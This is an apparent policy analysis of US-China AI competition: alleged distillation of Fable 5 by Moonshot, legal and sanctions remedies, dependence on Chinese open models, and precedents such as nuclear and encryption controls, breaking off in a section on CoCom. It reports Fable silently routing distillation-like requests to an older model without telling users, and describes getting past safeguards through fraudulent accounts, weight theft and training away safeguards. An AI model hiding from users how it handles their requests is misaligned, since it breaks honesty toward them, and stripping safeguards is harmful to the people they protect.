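Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Five days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would examine whether prominent Chinese open-weight models relied on stolen American intellectual property, and that it could impose sanctions if they did (SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026)). The next day, the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using Fable 5 and Nvidia chips to build K3 (Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot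 stole from Anthropic* (2026)). President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation. Schwartz, a reporter at The Information, reported that BIS was formally investigating the company's access to chips.

The dates limit what Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5. The public could use it for three days in June and then again for about two weeks before Moonshot announced K3. Pre-training a model of K3's size takes much longer, so Fable's answers can't have shaped K3's basic design or most of its training. They could have improved the last stage of training, where a few million good examples can make a large difference. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models for months before that.

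Moonshot attributes K3's performance to changes in its architecture. The Chinese government first replied directly on 27 July, when its Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless and without legal support in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). The ministry cited the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases as evidence against the accusations. The interval is a fair objection to the claim that Moonshot copied K3 wholesale from Fable, but it doesn't rule out distillation in the final stage of training, given how quickly MiniMax allegedly switched to a new model.

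The government has published little evidence against Moonshot. In November, two House committees, including Homeland Security, wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxies and fraudulent accounts to harvest American models' answers. As of early December, the Treasury did not appear to have announced sanctions on Moonshot.

### Does distillation copy skill or only test scores?

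Some sceptics expect distillation to raise benchmark scores more than the ability to complete long tasks. The simplest reason is that small errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99.7% of the time completes a five-step task 98.5% of the time, while a distilled copy that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 95% of the time. Over 100 steps, the original succeeds 74% of the time and the copy 37%.

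A copy also has trouble recovering from its own mistakes. The teacher's answers mostly show work that is going well, so a student that makes an unusual error ends up in a situation that its training rarely covered. Researchers who train robots by imitation have known about this problem for years. They usually address it by letting the student try the task and having an expert correct it, and a lab with access to a frontier model can use that model as the expert.

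Taboga reports that Kimi K3 ranked just behind Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test in which models carry out long business projects and deliver spreadsheets and presentations. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese labs copied only the ability to answer short questions. But in the British and American cyber tests, K3 completed much less of a simulated network attack than the best American models did.

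Fable's safeguards may help explain the difference. They block most hacking requests and pass them to an older model, so a distiller can collect plenty of frontier-level business work but few frontier-level attacks. However, the House committees cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could write complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which weakens this explanation. Nobody outside the labs knows how much any of these models' ability comes from distillation. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, treats its effectiveness and cost as unresolved.

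The effects of stopping distillation would be better evidence. The Business Times cites an unnamed person who said that increasingly effective safeguards had helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that such safeguards would affect some labs sooner than the chip rules would, because the safeguards interfere with post-training for the smaller releases between flagships. The safeguards and the chip rules arrived at almost the same time, so GLM-5.5's eventual release date won't show how much each contributed to the delay.

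### Copyright

Officials on both sides of the Pacific argue about stolen intellectual property, a term that covers several different rights. One of these, copyright, protects original works by human authors. The US Copyright Office holds that material a machine produced without enough human creative control has no author, and a federal appeals court reached a similar conclusion in 2025 about a computer-generated picture. Anthropic and OpenAI also assign any rights in an answer to the customer who asked for it. Neither company could therefore easily sue someone under copyright law for copying its model's answers.

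Copyright protection for model weights is less certain. A training program sets them automatically, which suggests they have no human author, although people choose the data and design the process. If copyright covers them, the developer could sue anyone who copied or hosted them. It could also sue in China, because international treaties oblige China to protect foreign works under its own law. Copyright in the weights would not help against distillation, because the student model's weights are not a copy of the teacher's.

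### Trade secrets and contracts

Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It clearly covers unpublished weights and training methods, and the previous cases against departing engineers relied on it. But answers that a developer sells to the public are not secret. American law also allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it.

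Collecting a model's outputs through deception may count as stealing a trade secret. In 2020 a federal appeals court considered a case in which a company had used a bot to copy millions of insurance quotes from a competitor's public website. Each quote was public, but the court held that taking enough of them could amount to stealing the secret database behind them. A developer could make the same argument about the tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts used to copy its model's outputs. The argument should be stronger for reasoning that the developer hides from users. OpenAI says people linked to Moonshot tried to extract such reasoning.

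The developer could sue the lab, the proxy service, or an American company that knowingly used the stolen secret. The federal statute applies to conduct abroad if part of it took place in the United States, and requests to American servers might qualify. In 2024 an appeals court upheld the statute's use against the Chinese radio maker Hytera, which had sold products worldwide that contained Motorola's secrets. An American court can seize property in the United States to collect the money, but collecting from assets in China is harder because Chinese courts enforce American judgments selectively and have shown little willingness to do so in intellectual property cases.

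Contract law is better suited to distillation than intellectual property law. American developers' terms of service generally prohibit customers from using a model's answers to build competing models, and the developer doesn't have to prove that the answers were secret or original. It can close the account without going to court. To win damages, it first has to show who accepted the terms, which is difficult if the account belongs to a reseller or was opened under a false name. If a lab finds the answers in a public dataset, it hasn't accepted the terms and isn't bound by them.

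Copyright law may also make a developer's terms harder to enforce. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a case that X, formerly Twitter, brought under its terms to stop a company from copying users' public posts. He reasoned that X couldn't create a private copyright system for material it didn't own. A court might reject a ban on reusing a model's answers for the same reason, since nobody owns them, although this reasoning wouldn't excuse the use of false identities. If the terms call for arbitration, the developer has a better chance of enforcing a ruling in China, which has joined the treaty under which countries enforce each other's arbitration awards.

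### Patents and sanctions

A patent protects an invention even against someone who arrived at it independently. Google holds American patents on the Transformer and on a form of distillation. But the inventor has to publish how the invention works, so a patent is a poor way to hide a method from rivals. A competitor that trains a model in secret also leaves little evidence of which methods it used.

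Patents apply only in the country that granted them, so a Chinese lab that trains a model in China doesn't infringe an American patent on the training method. American law prohibits importing a product made abroad with a patented process, but a federal appeals court decided in 2003 that this covers physical goods, not information. Model weights look much more like information. An American patent on how a model runs would be more useful, because its owner could sue American companies that host the model. A developer could also sue in China if it had a Chinese patent.

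The American government can impose sanctions without a lawsuit. Under a law that took effect in January 2023, the president must sanction foreigners who take part in or knowingly benefit from significant thefts of American trade secrets that threaten national security or the economy. The government can freeze their American assets and forbid Americans to deal with them. It can also put a company on the Entity List, which makes it much harder for the company to buy American technology. The government enforces these restrictions by penalizing anyone within American reach who ignores them, so it doesn't need a Chinese court's cooperation.

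That reach is considerable for a company that wants American customers, cloud services or investors. But Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025, and in June 2026 CAISI still judged its GLM-5.2 to be only six months behind the frontier. Sanctions also can't recall published weights. Congress has excluded "informational materials" from the president's main sanctions powers, and defenders of open models would probably argue that weights qualify. American users would object too. The Chinese ministry says nearly 200 American start-ups have asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

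### Would a ban on distillation also restrict ordinary learning?

Laboratories routinely use distillation to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard practice begins. Kratsios answers by distinguishing legitimate distillation from "large-scale, covert industrial distillation", as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports. He does not specify what counts as large-scale.

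Chinese officials accuse Washington of a double standard, because American companies distil Chinese models. A good example is Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up that began the post-training of its Inkling model with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot permitted this by publishing K2.5 for others to build on, whereas Anthropic prohibits competitors from training on Claude. Still, a lack of permission is a weak basis for calling distillation theft when the American labs trained their own models on books and websites without asking. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, though he didn't excuse its collection of pirated copies.

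A broad ban would also be hard to apply. People post models' answers online every day, so any lab that trains on recent web pages also trains on those answers. Academic researchers use one model's answers to study or improve another. Anthropic ran into this problem when it launched Fable 5. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that Fable passed requests that looked like distillation to an older model without telling the user. AI researchers complained that Anthropic was misleading them and hampering open research. Two days after the launch, Anthropic apologised and began to notify users.

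A rule against deception would do less damage than a rule against learning from a model's answers, because it would not restrict researchers or ordinary customers. False identities, stolen payment details and the resale of access to banned customers are wrong whatever the buyer does with the model, and developers can document them. Rivals could still collect answers that other people have published, but this would be slower, and the answers would be older and less suited to the skills they want.

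### Theft of the weights

Stealing the weights would give a rival the complete model instead of an approximation. In 2024 researchers at the think tank RAND listed 38 ways to do it, from bribing employees to breaking into the servers. No leading American developer appears to have confirmed such a theft. The size of the file offers some protection. At eight bits per weight, a model as large as K3 would take about six hours to copy over a gigabit connection, but 26 days if the developer limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits a second, which would give security staff much longer to notice. Text answers need little bandwidth, so the limit needn't inconvenience customers, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to use one. The theft would clearly be a crime and violate trade-secret law, but no American court could make a foreign intelligence service delete its copy. With enough chips to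 run the stolen model, the thief could train away its safeguards and distil it without a developer watching the traffic.

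## How does economic dependence change what governments can enforce?

A government may have the legal power to restrict a product but hesitate to use it because its own companies would suffer. Economic embedding means that firms, revenues and public services depend on an AI product, so cutting it off would do economic harm. This dependence makes restrictions harder for a government whose own economy uses the product, and gives leverage to a government that controls the supply. How strong that leverage is depends on what users would still have if the supplier stopped cooperating.

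### How dependence builds up

A company usually starts by trying a model on one task, such as sorting customer complaints. If the trial goes well, engineers connect the model to the company's databases, write instructions tailored to the model, and perhaps train it further on the company's own data. They would have to repeat most of this work, and the testing, to switch to another model.

The cost of a ban to such a company is roughly

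S + (p₂ − p₁) × q × T,

where S is the one-off cost of switching, p₁ is the price of the banned model, p₂ is the price of the best permitted substitute, q is monthly use, and T is the number of months until a substitute becomes as cheap. Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a month for a Chinese model, a substitute costs ten times as much, and switching costs $500,000. The higher price would cost the firm more than the switch itself after only 17 days. A firm that could switch easily may therefore still have a strong reason to oppose a ban.

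Suppliers and investors also gain reasons to oppose restrictions. American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese labs, according to a Forbes estimate cited in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). When the White House and Congress considered banning or severely limiting open models like Kimi K3 in July, Silicon Valley overwhelmingly pushed back, according to Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*. The industry's open letter that month, published by Microsoft (2026), argued that open weights assure customers they won't be "locked into a single provider". CNAS (2026) points out that the letter doesn't mention China.

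### How much do American companies rely on Chinese models?

In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. They found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model without signing a contract with its developer, then adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies buy.

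The available numbers are therefore only rough guides. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the previous year on the leading site for open models, but a company may download the same model many times or never use it. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different models. In August, 60% of American token usage there went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that such data could "drastically understate" Chinese models' reach, because they miss companies that run a model on their own machines. They could also overstate it, since OpenRouter attracts customers who shop around, while many large firms buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

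Three companies told the committees more about their use of Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. DoorDash has spent at least $5,000 running each of 25 Chinese model families. It estimated that replacing a model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to a different model almost immediately.

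Low prices seem to keep these customers more than the difficulty of switching does. Through an API, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) describes Lindy, a start-up with over two dozen employees that was spending more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll. It moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek V4, which Lindy's founder said was ten times cheaper. Lindy could presumably switch again, but it would lose the saving.

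Cursor may find it easier to stop using Chinese models because SpaceX, which bought it in August, makes its own Grok models and can supply a substitute. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, Cursor told the committees it would "explore phasing out" Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

The committees call the trend alarming but recommend fairly narrow bans, which would keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. For everyone else, they propose standards for disclosing where a model came from and a national programme to build American open models. The best American open model came tenth in the independent ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese ones. A good domestic alternative would lower p₂ and make a later ban easier to enforce. They also suggest letting American developers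 train legally on frontier models' outputs, which Uren expects to horrify OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What can a supplier withhold?

In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that trade gives a country power over another when it can interrupt that trade and the other can't easily replace it. In AI, this power varies widely between products.

| Product | What the supplier can withhold | What the customer keeps |
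|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | All access, within hours | Its own data and past answers |
| Open-weight model | Future versions and technical help | The downloaded weights |
| AI chips | New chips, repairs and software updates | Chips already in use |

Several governments have paid for models that depend on China in the second way. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it came out in March, received money from the government's Geniac programme. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Another Geniac model, from the lab Abeja, uses Qwen, and so does Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion.

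CNAS (2026) argues that widespread adoption of Chinese models gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage through "structural dependencies". Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the strategy to Huawei's in telecoms, with developers giving away the weights and selling the products around them. The comparison fits customers who also buy Chinese cloud services or chips much better than those who only download the weights. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees they had never paid a Chinese developer. If China stopped all releases tomorrow, models already built on Chinese weights would keep working, but their next versions would need another base, so Chinese leverage would build up over months.

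However, low prices may not last. New licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Chinese developers are losing money in a price war. Hindustan Times reports that the shares of MiniMax and Z.ai had fallen by 91% and 85% from their highs in 2026. Whatever Beijing wants, Chinese developers may have to charge foreign users more or publish less.

Customers of American hosted models learned in June how quickly they can lose access. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the US order against Anthropic's models, and its founder publicly lamented the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models", according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. This was good marketing for Z.ai, but there is little sign that the cut-off drove many customers away from American models. Anthropic's stock market debut in November broke records, so investors apparently didn't expect foreign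 customers to abandon it. The European Union was preparing laws to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, but it still joined an American-led AI supply-chain coalition in the same month as the cut-off.

### Do chipmakers depend on Chinese sales?

Nvidia's annual reports show that China, including Hong Kong, provided 26% of its revenue in the year to January 2022 and 13% in the year to January 2025. Nvidia's sales there more than doubled, but its sales elsewhere grew much faster. Makers of chipmaking tools rely on China more. China accounted for 42% of Lam Research's revenue in the year to June 2024 and 36% of ASML's in 2024, partly because Chinese factories were stockpiling tools before further restrictions.

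These figures help explain why toolmakers and their governments resisted some controls. They explain American policy on Nvidia less well, because Washington approved sales of the H200 after Nvidia's reliance on China had halved. President Trump had said in December 2025 that the government would take 25% of the proceeds, which gave Washington its own financial interest in allowing the sales.

### Manus: China reverses a completed purchase

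Manus sells an AI agent for multi-step tasks. It didn't train a frontier model, and its agent launched in 2025 on other companies' models, including Claude. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in China. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) dates the company's $75 million funding round, led by the American firm Benchmark, to May 2025. Butterfly Effect then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and reincorporated in Singapore, which let it avoid American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI.

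Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it would buy Manus for about $2 billion, and completed the purchase early in 2026. Chinese regulators began a review in January. In March they barred two co-founders from leaving China, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered the companies to undo the deal.

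China claimed authority over Manus, a Singaporean company, because engineers had built its technology in Beijing and Wuhan, according to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. The article cites a New York Times report that the development teams were still in those cities when Meta bought Manus. But *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites media reports that Manus had ceased all operations in China. If those reports are right, Beijing had little leverage over the company except through its founders.

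Beijing had some leverage over Meta. Facebook is blocked in China, but Chinese advertisers trying to reach foreign customers provided about 11% of Meta's revenue in 2024. That income and the founders' situation probably mattered more than the legal claim.

Meta had already put Manus's technology into some of its products. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that the order was mainly a warning, because a completed deal is hard to undo. Yet *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reported that Meta had cut all operational and data-sharing ties by 12 June. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that early investors including Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund planned to buy the company back for $2 billion. Manus told affected users to back up the data they had generated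 since Meta announced the purchase, then deleted it. Manus was independent again on 1 September, four months after the order.

Manus doesn't seem to have suffered much. In October it raised over $500 million at a reported valuation of $4 billion (Boursorama, *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*), twice what Meta had paid. The company stayed in Singapore but began hiring a team to build products for China.

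The reversal was relatively easy because Meta had owned the company for only a few months and the earlier investors wanted it back. After five years of shared code and customers, it would have been much harder. Other founders may also have learned from the order to leave sooner. Duncan Clark, a consultant and early adviser to Alibaba, concluded that "if you start in China, you stay in China". Hindustan Times reported that some founders now arrive in Singapore with little more than an idea, giving up Chinese subsidies to build their companies abroad from the beginning.

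### Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment

The House committees cite Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment, as an example of the danger of waiting. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the companies' equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked.

A 2020 law required carriers that received certain federal subsidies to remove the equipment, and promised to reimburse small ones. The Federal Communications Commission approved about $5 billion in costs across 126 applications, an average of about $40 million each. Congress had provided only $1.9 billion, so carriers could initially recover 39.5% of their approved costs. Congress supplied the other $3 billion or so in December 2024, 12 years after the warning. These costs covered only a small part of the market, because the largest American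 carriers had mostly avoided Huawei.

Models should be cheaper to replace because no crew has to climb a remote tower. DoorDash's slowest replacement would take six months. Its 25 Chinese model families imply a minimum of only $125,000 in running costs, though the true figure could be much higher. Neither figure includes the cost of replacing them. However, the $5 billion paid mostly for a one-time change, while a company that gives up a cheap model pays more every month.

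Chinese models would be harder to find than Huawei equipment. A carrier knows where its towers are, but outsiders had to discover that Composer 2 and Rakuten AI 3.0 were built on Chinese models. A ban that relied on companies to report their own use would miss those that had unknowingly bought a product containing a Chinese model. So although removing Chinese models might cost less per user than removing Huawei equipment did, more of them might remain in use.

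Governments sometimes accept that they can't remove what people already own. By the time the US government acted against foreign-made drones in December 2025, police departments, farmers and power companies relied on drones from the Chinese company DJI, and the government restricted only new drone models and components. Acting earlier is easier, but evidence of harm is usually weaker then. David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980, and officials deciding on open AI models face it now.

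### Does adoption matter more than the frontier?

Banning cheap Chinese models would also slow American companies' use of AI. If Jeffrey Ding is right, that slowdown could hurt the United States more than a narrower lead at the frontier would. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that technologies such as electricity deliver most of their benefits decades after they are invented, once ordinary firms have redesigned their work around them. A country therefore needs many competent engineers who can adapt the technology more than it needs a few brilliant inventors.

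*Beyond the Frontier* (Curtis, 2026) reports that Britain in the first industrial revolution and the United States in the next two spread the most important technologies through their economies better than their rivals did, though they didn't necessarily invent them. In the second industrial revolution, Germany led in chemicals, but Ding credits America's rise to how widely it trained mechanical engineers.

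Curtis thinks China is now pulling ahead in spreading technology because of its long-term planning and the roads, ports and digital networks it has built abroad. USCC's *Two Loops*, from a US congressional commission, adds that using AI in factories and robots may give China data that American developers can't easily obtain. But Ding argued in 2023 that China was much worse at spreading new technologies through its economy than at inventing them, so his theory can be right without favouring China.

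The opposing view is that AI breaks the historical pattern because, unlike electric motors, AI models already do part of the research that improves them. If that work speeds up enough, a lead of a few months could become decisive long before a rival gains much from wide adoption. Some capabilities also need very few users. A handful of people with a model that finds unknown software vulnerabilities could do serious damage, even if most of their country's firms had never used AI.

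Ding has only three historical cases, and no earlier technology improved itself in this way. The evidence so far favours him for ordinary business, since companies like Airbnb get useful work from models well behind the frontier. The opposing view fits cyber attack and defence better. Chip controls can still be useful if Ding is right, because a country also needs chips to run AI for millions of users. His theory is a stronger argument against denying a country's own firms cheap models than against chip controls.

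### Two blocs and the pressure on Singapore

Washington and Beijing have each begun to organise their partners around this dependence. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the AI supply chain, including minerals and chips. It had about two dozen members by August 2026. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. unwire.hk's *美國擬逼 35 國選 AI 陣營 美國中國二揀一否則可能被杯葛* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil and Serbia among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries.

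In August, Reuters obtained a draft American letter to 35 governments that had signed a looser, non-binding statement on AI in June. Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* quotes the letter's warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft said they couldn't combine Pax Silica with rival initiatives that had conflicting expectations. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both blocs. It has rare earths and other minerals that Pax Silica needs, so expelling it would also hurt the coalition.

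Singapore has more to lose. A commentary in Caixin Global says the Trump administration assured Singapore in May that joining Pax Silica didn't mean choosing between the United States and China, and that by August Singapore had received a letter telling it to choose. Reuters, however, had seen only a draft, and Business Today's *Can’t have both* noted that it was unclear when Washington would send it or whether the text would change. Singapore also wasn't known to have joined WAICO, so it could have accepted the draft's wording without leaving any organization.

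A demand to give up Chinese technology itself would be far more serious. Caixin Global's commentary argues that banning Chinese models would hollow out Singapore's economy and wouldn't work, because anyone can download them. "Hollow out" is probably too strong, since companies could switch to American or European models at some cost. But Washington's leverage over Singapore comes mainly from its power to refuse licences for new chip shipments to the country's data centres, and it would have trouble finding out whether a company there was running a Chinese model such as Qwen on chips the company already had.

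## What happened with earlier technologies that states tried to contain?

Governments tried to control the spread of several powerful technologies before AI. Both sides of the AI debate cite these precedents, and each usually picks the one that supports its position. The four in the table had very different outcomes.

| Technology | What governments controlled | Who had to cooperate | How long it held | What ended or weakened it |
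|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium, plutonium and the plants that make them | Nearly all states, above all the two superpowers | Since the 1970s, with a few failures | Still in force, though some determined states got around it |
| Strong encryption | Software and devices sent abroad | American companies and programmers | Until 2000 | Publication, foreign products and pressure from industry |
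| Machine tools and computers | Equipment with military uses | 17 allied governments | 1950 to 1994, with leaks | The end of the Cold War |
| Commercial spyware | Exports of hacking tools, and named companies | Every country where a vendor could set up | Leaky since the first joint rules in 2013 | Vendors moved to other countries |

### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who leads a philanthropic programme on nuclear risk, writes in Asterisk that only nine have them today.

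A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope a bomb uses, and separating it takes a large industrial plant. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and another plant has to extract it from the spent fuel. Inspectors can watch these plants, and exporters can refuse to sell parts for them.

Exporters were slow to contain nuclear technology. From the 1950s the United States shared civilian nuclear technology through its Atoms for Peace programme, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was weak at first. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device that it called peaceful. The main exporters then agreed on a list of items that they would sell only under international inspection, and the treaty had 91 members by 1975, up from 46. Since then only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have built weapons, and South Africa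 dismantled its own.

Scarce material can't fully explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons, because about two dozen others have some ability to build a bomb but don't build one. The superpowers promised to protect allies that went without the bomb, and countries that broke nonproliferation rules risked sanctions or even air strikes. Robichaud concludes that most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against the bomb.

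Skill was another barrier. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that blueprints leave out much of what a weapons builder needs to know. They suggest that if designers stopped work for two generations, their successors would have to reinvent the bomb rather than copy it.

Their evidence starts with Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the first bombs. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints the paper, describes how physicists expected the design to be easy once they had the material. The first plan provided for 43 people, including five secretaries, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. In 1944, the laboratory discovered that plutonium from reactors emitted far more stray neutrons than its early samples had. The planned design fired one piece of plutonium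 into another, and the neutrons would have set off the reaction before the pieces had fully joined. The laboratory had to switch to a much harder design, which used explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides.

The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in June 1945. It still took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Soviet engineers also had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war, so we can't tell from the four years alone how much of the delay came from missing skills.

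*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's 2013 article in the CIA's journal, notes that designers at Livermore, a second American laboratory, had access to all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, yet their first two tests failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. But Livermore was trying new designs and materials, which would have made failure more likely for anyone. The article also cites press reports that China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough uranium for two weapons in 1982, with little apparent effect on how soon Pakistan built its own bomb.

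A 1960s experiment provides evidence on the other side. Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes this "Nth Country Experiment", which produced a credible design. The physicists didn't have to build the bomb, however, and MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is mostly about building. The two sociologists concede that newcomers know a bomb is possible, can borrow skills from civilian nuclear power, and might manage a crude device fairly quickly. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme but doesn't stop it.

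Tacit knowledge can also become part of a machine. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that once depended on a technician with "golden hands" and that laboratories now perform with standard equipment. Published training software may be doing the same for AI. AI engineers can also practise more easily than bomb designers, because they can run small experiments every day without using up scarce material or being detected by seismometers.

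People who compare AI with nuclear weapons usually argue that both have a physical bottleneck, advanced chips for AI and enriched uranium for bombs. Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept this in *AI and the A-bomb* but consider the differences more important. A reactor can produce electricity without the steps specific to bomb-making, so inspectors know what to look for. An AI model that helps chemists find drugs may also help someone make a nerve agent, without any separate step that inspectors could look for.

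Model weights resemble uranium even less than chips do. International inspectors treat about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for one bomb. A thief who takes that much can't multiply it, and the owner can detect the loss by weighing what is left. Copying weights leaves the original in place, and each further copy costs almost nothing. A bomb also needs a minimum amount of uranium, set by physics, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by about two thirds a year, even on a low estimate.

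Another difference is that most governments could give up nuclear weapons without depriving their citizens of anything they used. Few would give up frontier AI so readily. Much of the nonproliferation system's success came from reducing governments' demand for weapons, whereas AI controls have so far almost entirely restricted supply.

### Encryption in the 1990s

The US government classed strong encryption as a munition because it wanted to keep reading foreign communications. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys. For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion keys. A computer that tried a billion keys a second would try them all in 18 minutes. With the 128-bit keys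 that Americans could buy at home, it would need about 10^22 years.

Strong encryption spread despite export controls. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years on his case but brought no charges. Printed books were exempt from the controls, so MIT Press published PGP's source code (the text that programmers write) as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program.

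The rules covered encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short code that nobody can reverse. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, thought this distinction was absurd and wrote Snuffle, a program that could turn a hash function into an encryption system. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it, and he sued in 1995.

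In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit reviewed US export rules that treated posting encryption code online as an export if foreigners could reach it. Officials could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy, and applicants couldn't appeal to a court. The government argued that source code was different from ordinary speech because it could control a computer. Two of the three judges disagreed, reasoning that a computer can't run source code until another program translates it, and that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. They held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on publication.

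The *Bernstein* ruling had little legal effect, though people often credit it with ending the controls on encryption exports. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) warned within days that it was a "huge 'if'" whether the decision would stand. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the appeals court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before that rehearing, and Bernstein lost in 2003 because the trial judge found he no longer had standing to sue.

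Commercial pressure probably mattered at least as much as the lawsuit. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, so the export limits were costing American companies sales while doing little to keep encryption from foreigners. From January 2000 companies could export strong consumer encryption after a single review, and programmers could post source code if they notified the government.

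The controls did affect ordinary users. Experts abroad could get strong encryption throughout the decade, but many other people used the weak version that came with their browser. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues for treating AI similarly. It classes AI as "dual-use software" and reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Most later estimates, however, still put Chinese models at least four months behind. The comparison fits open-weight models best, because nobody can recall them after release either.

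Foreign customers of a hosted frontier model receive only its answers, so they can't scan or repost the model itself, as people did with PGP's source code. PGP also ran on any personal computer, whereas even a compressed copy of Kimi K3 needs at least five of the newest data-centre chips.

*Bernstein* may not help people who want to publish weights either. The judges based their reasoning on source code that people can read, and expressly left open whether the same reasoning would apply to object code, the version a computer runs. Nobody can read trillions of weights as an explanation of an idea. In 2000, another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but that ruling leaves the same question open.

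### CoCom and the Soviet Union

From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated controls on exports to communist countries through CoCom, a committee based in Paris. Members agreed on lists of military, nuclear and dual-use goods, and each enforced the lists under its own laws. Wikipedia's *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls* lists 17 members in total. China faced stricter rules than the Soviet Union until 1957, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?*.

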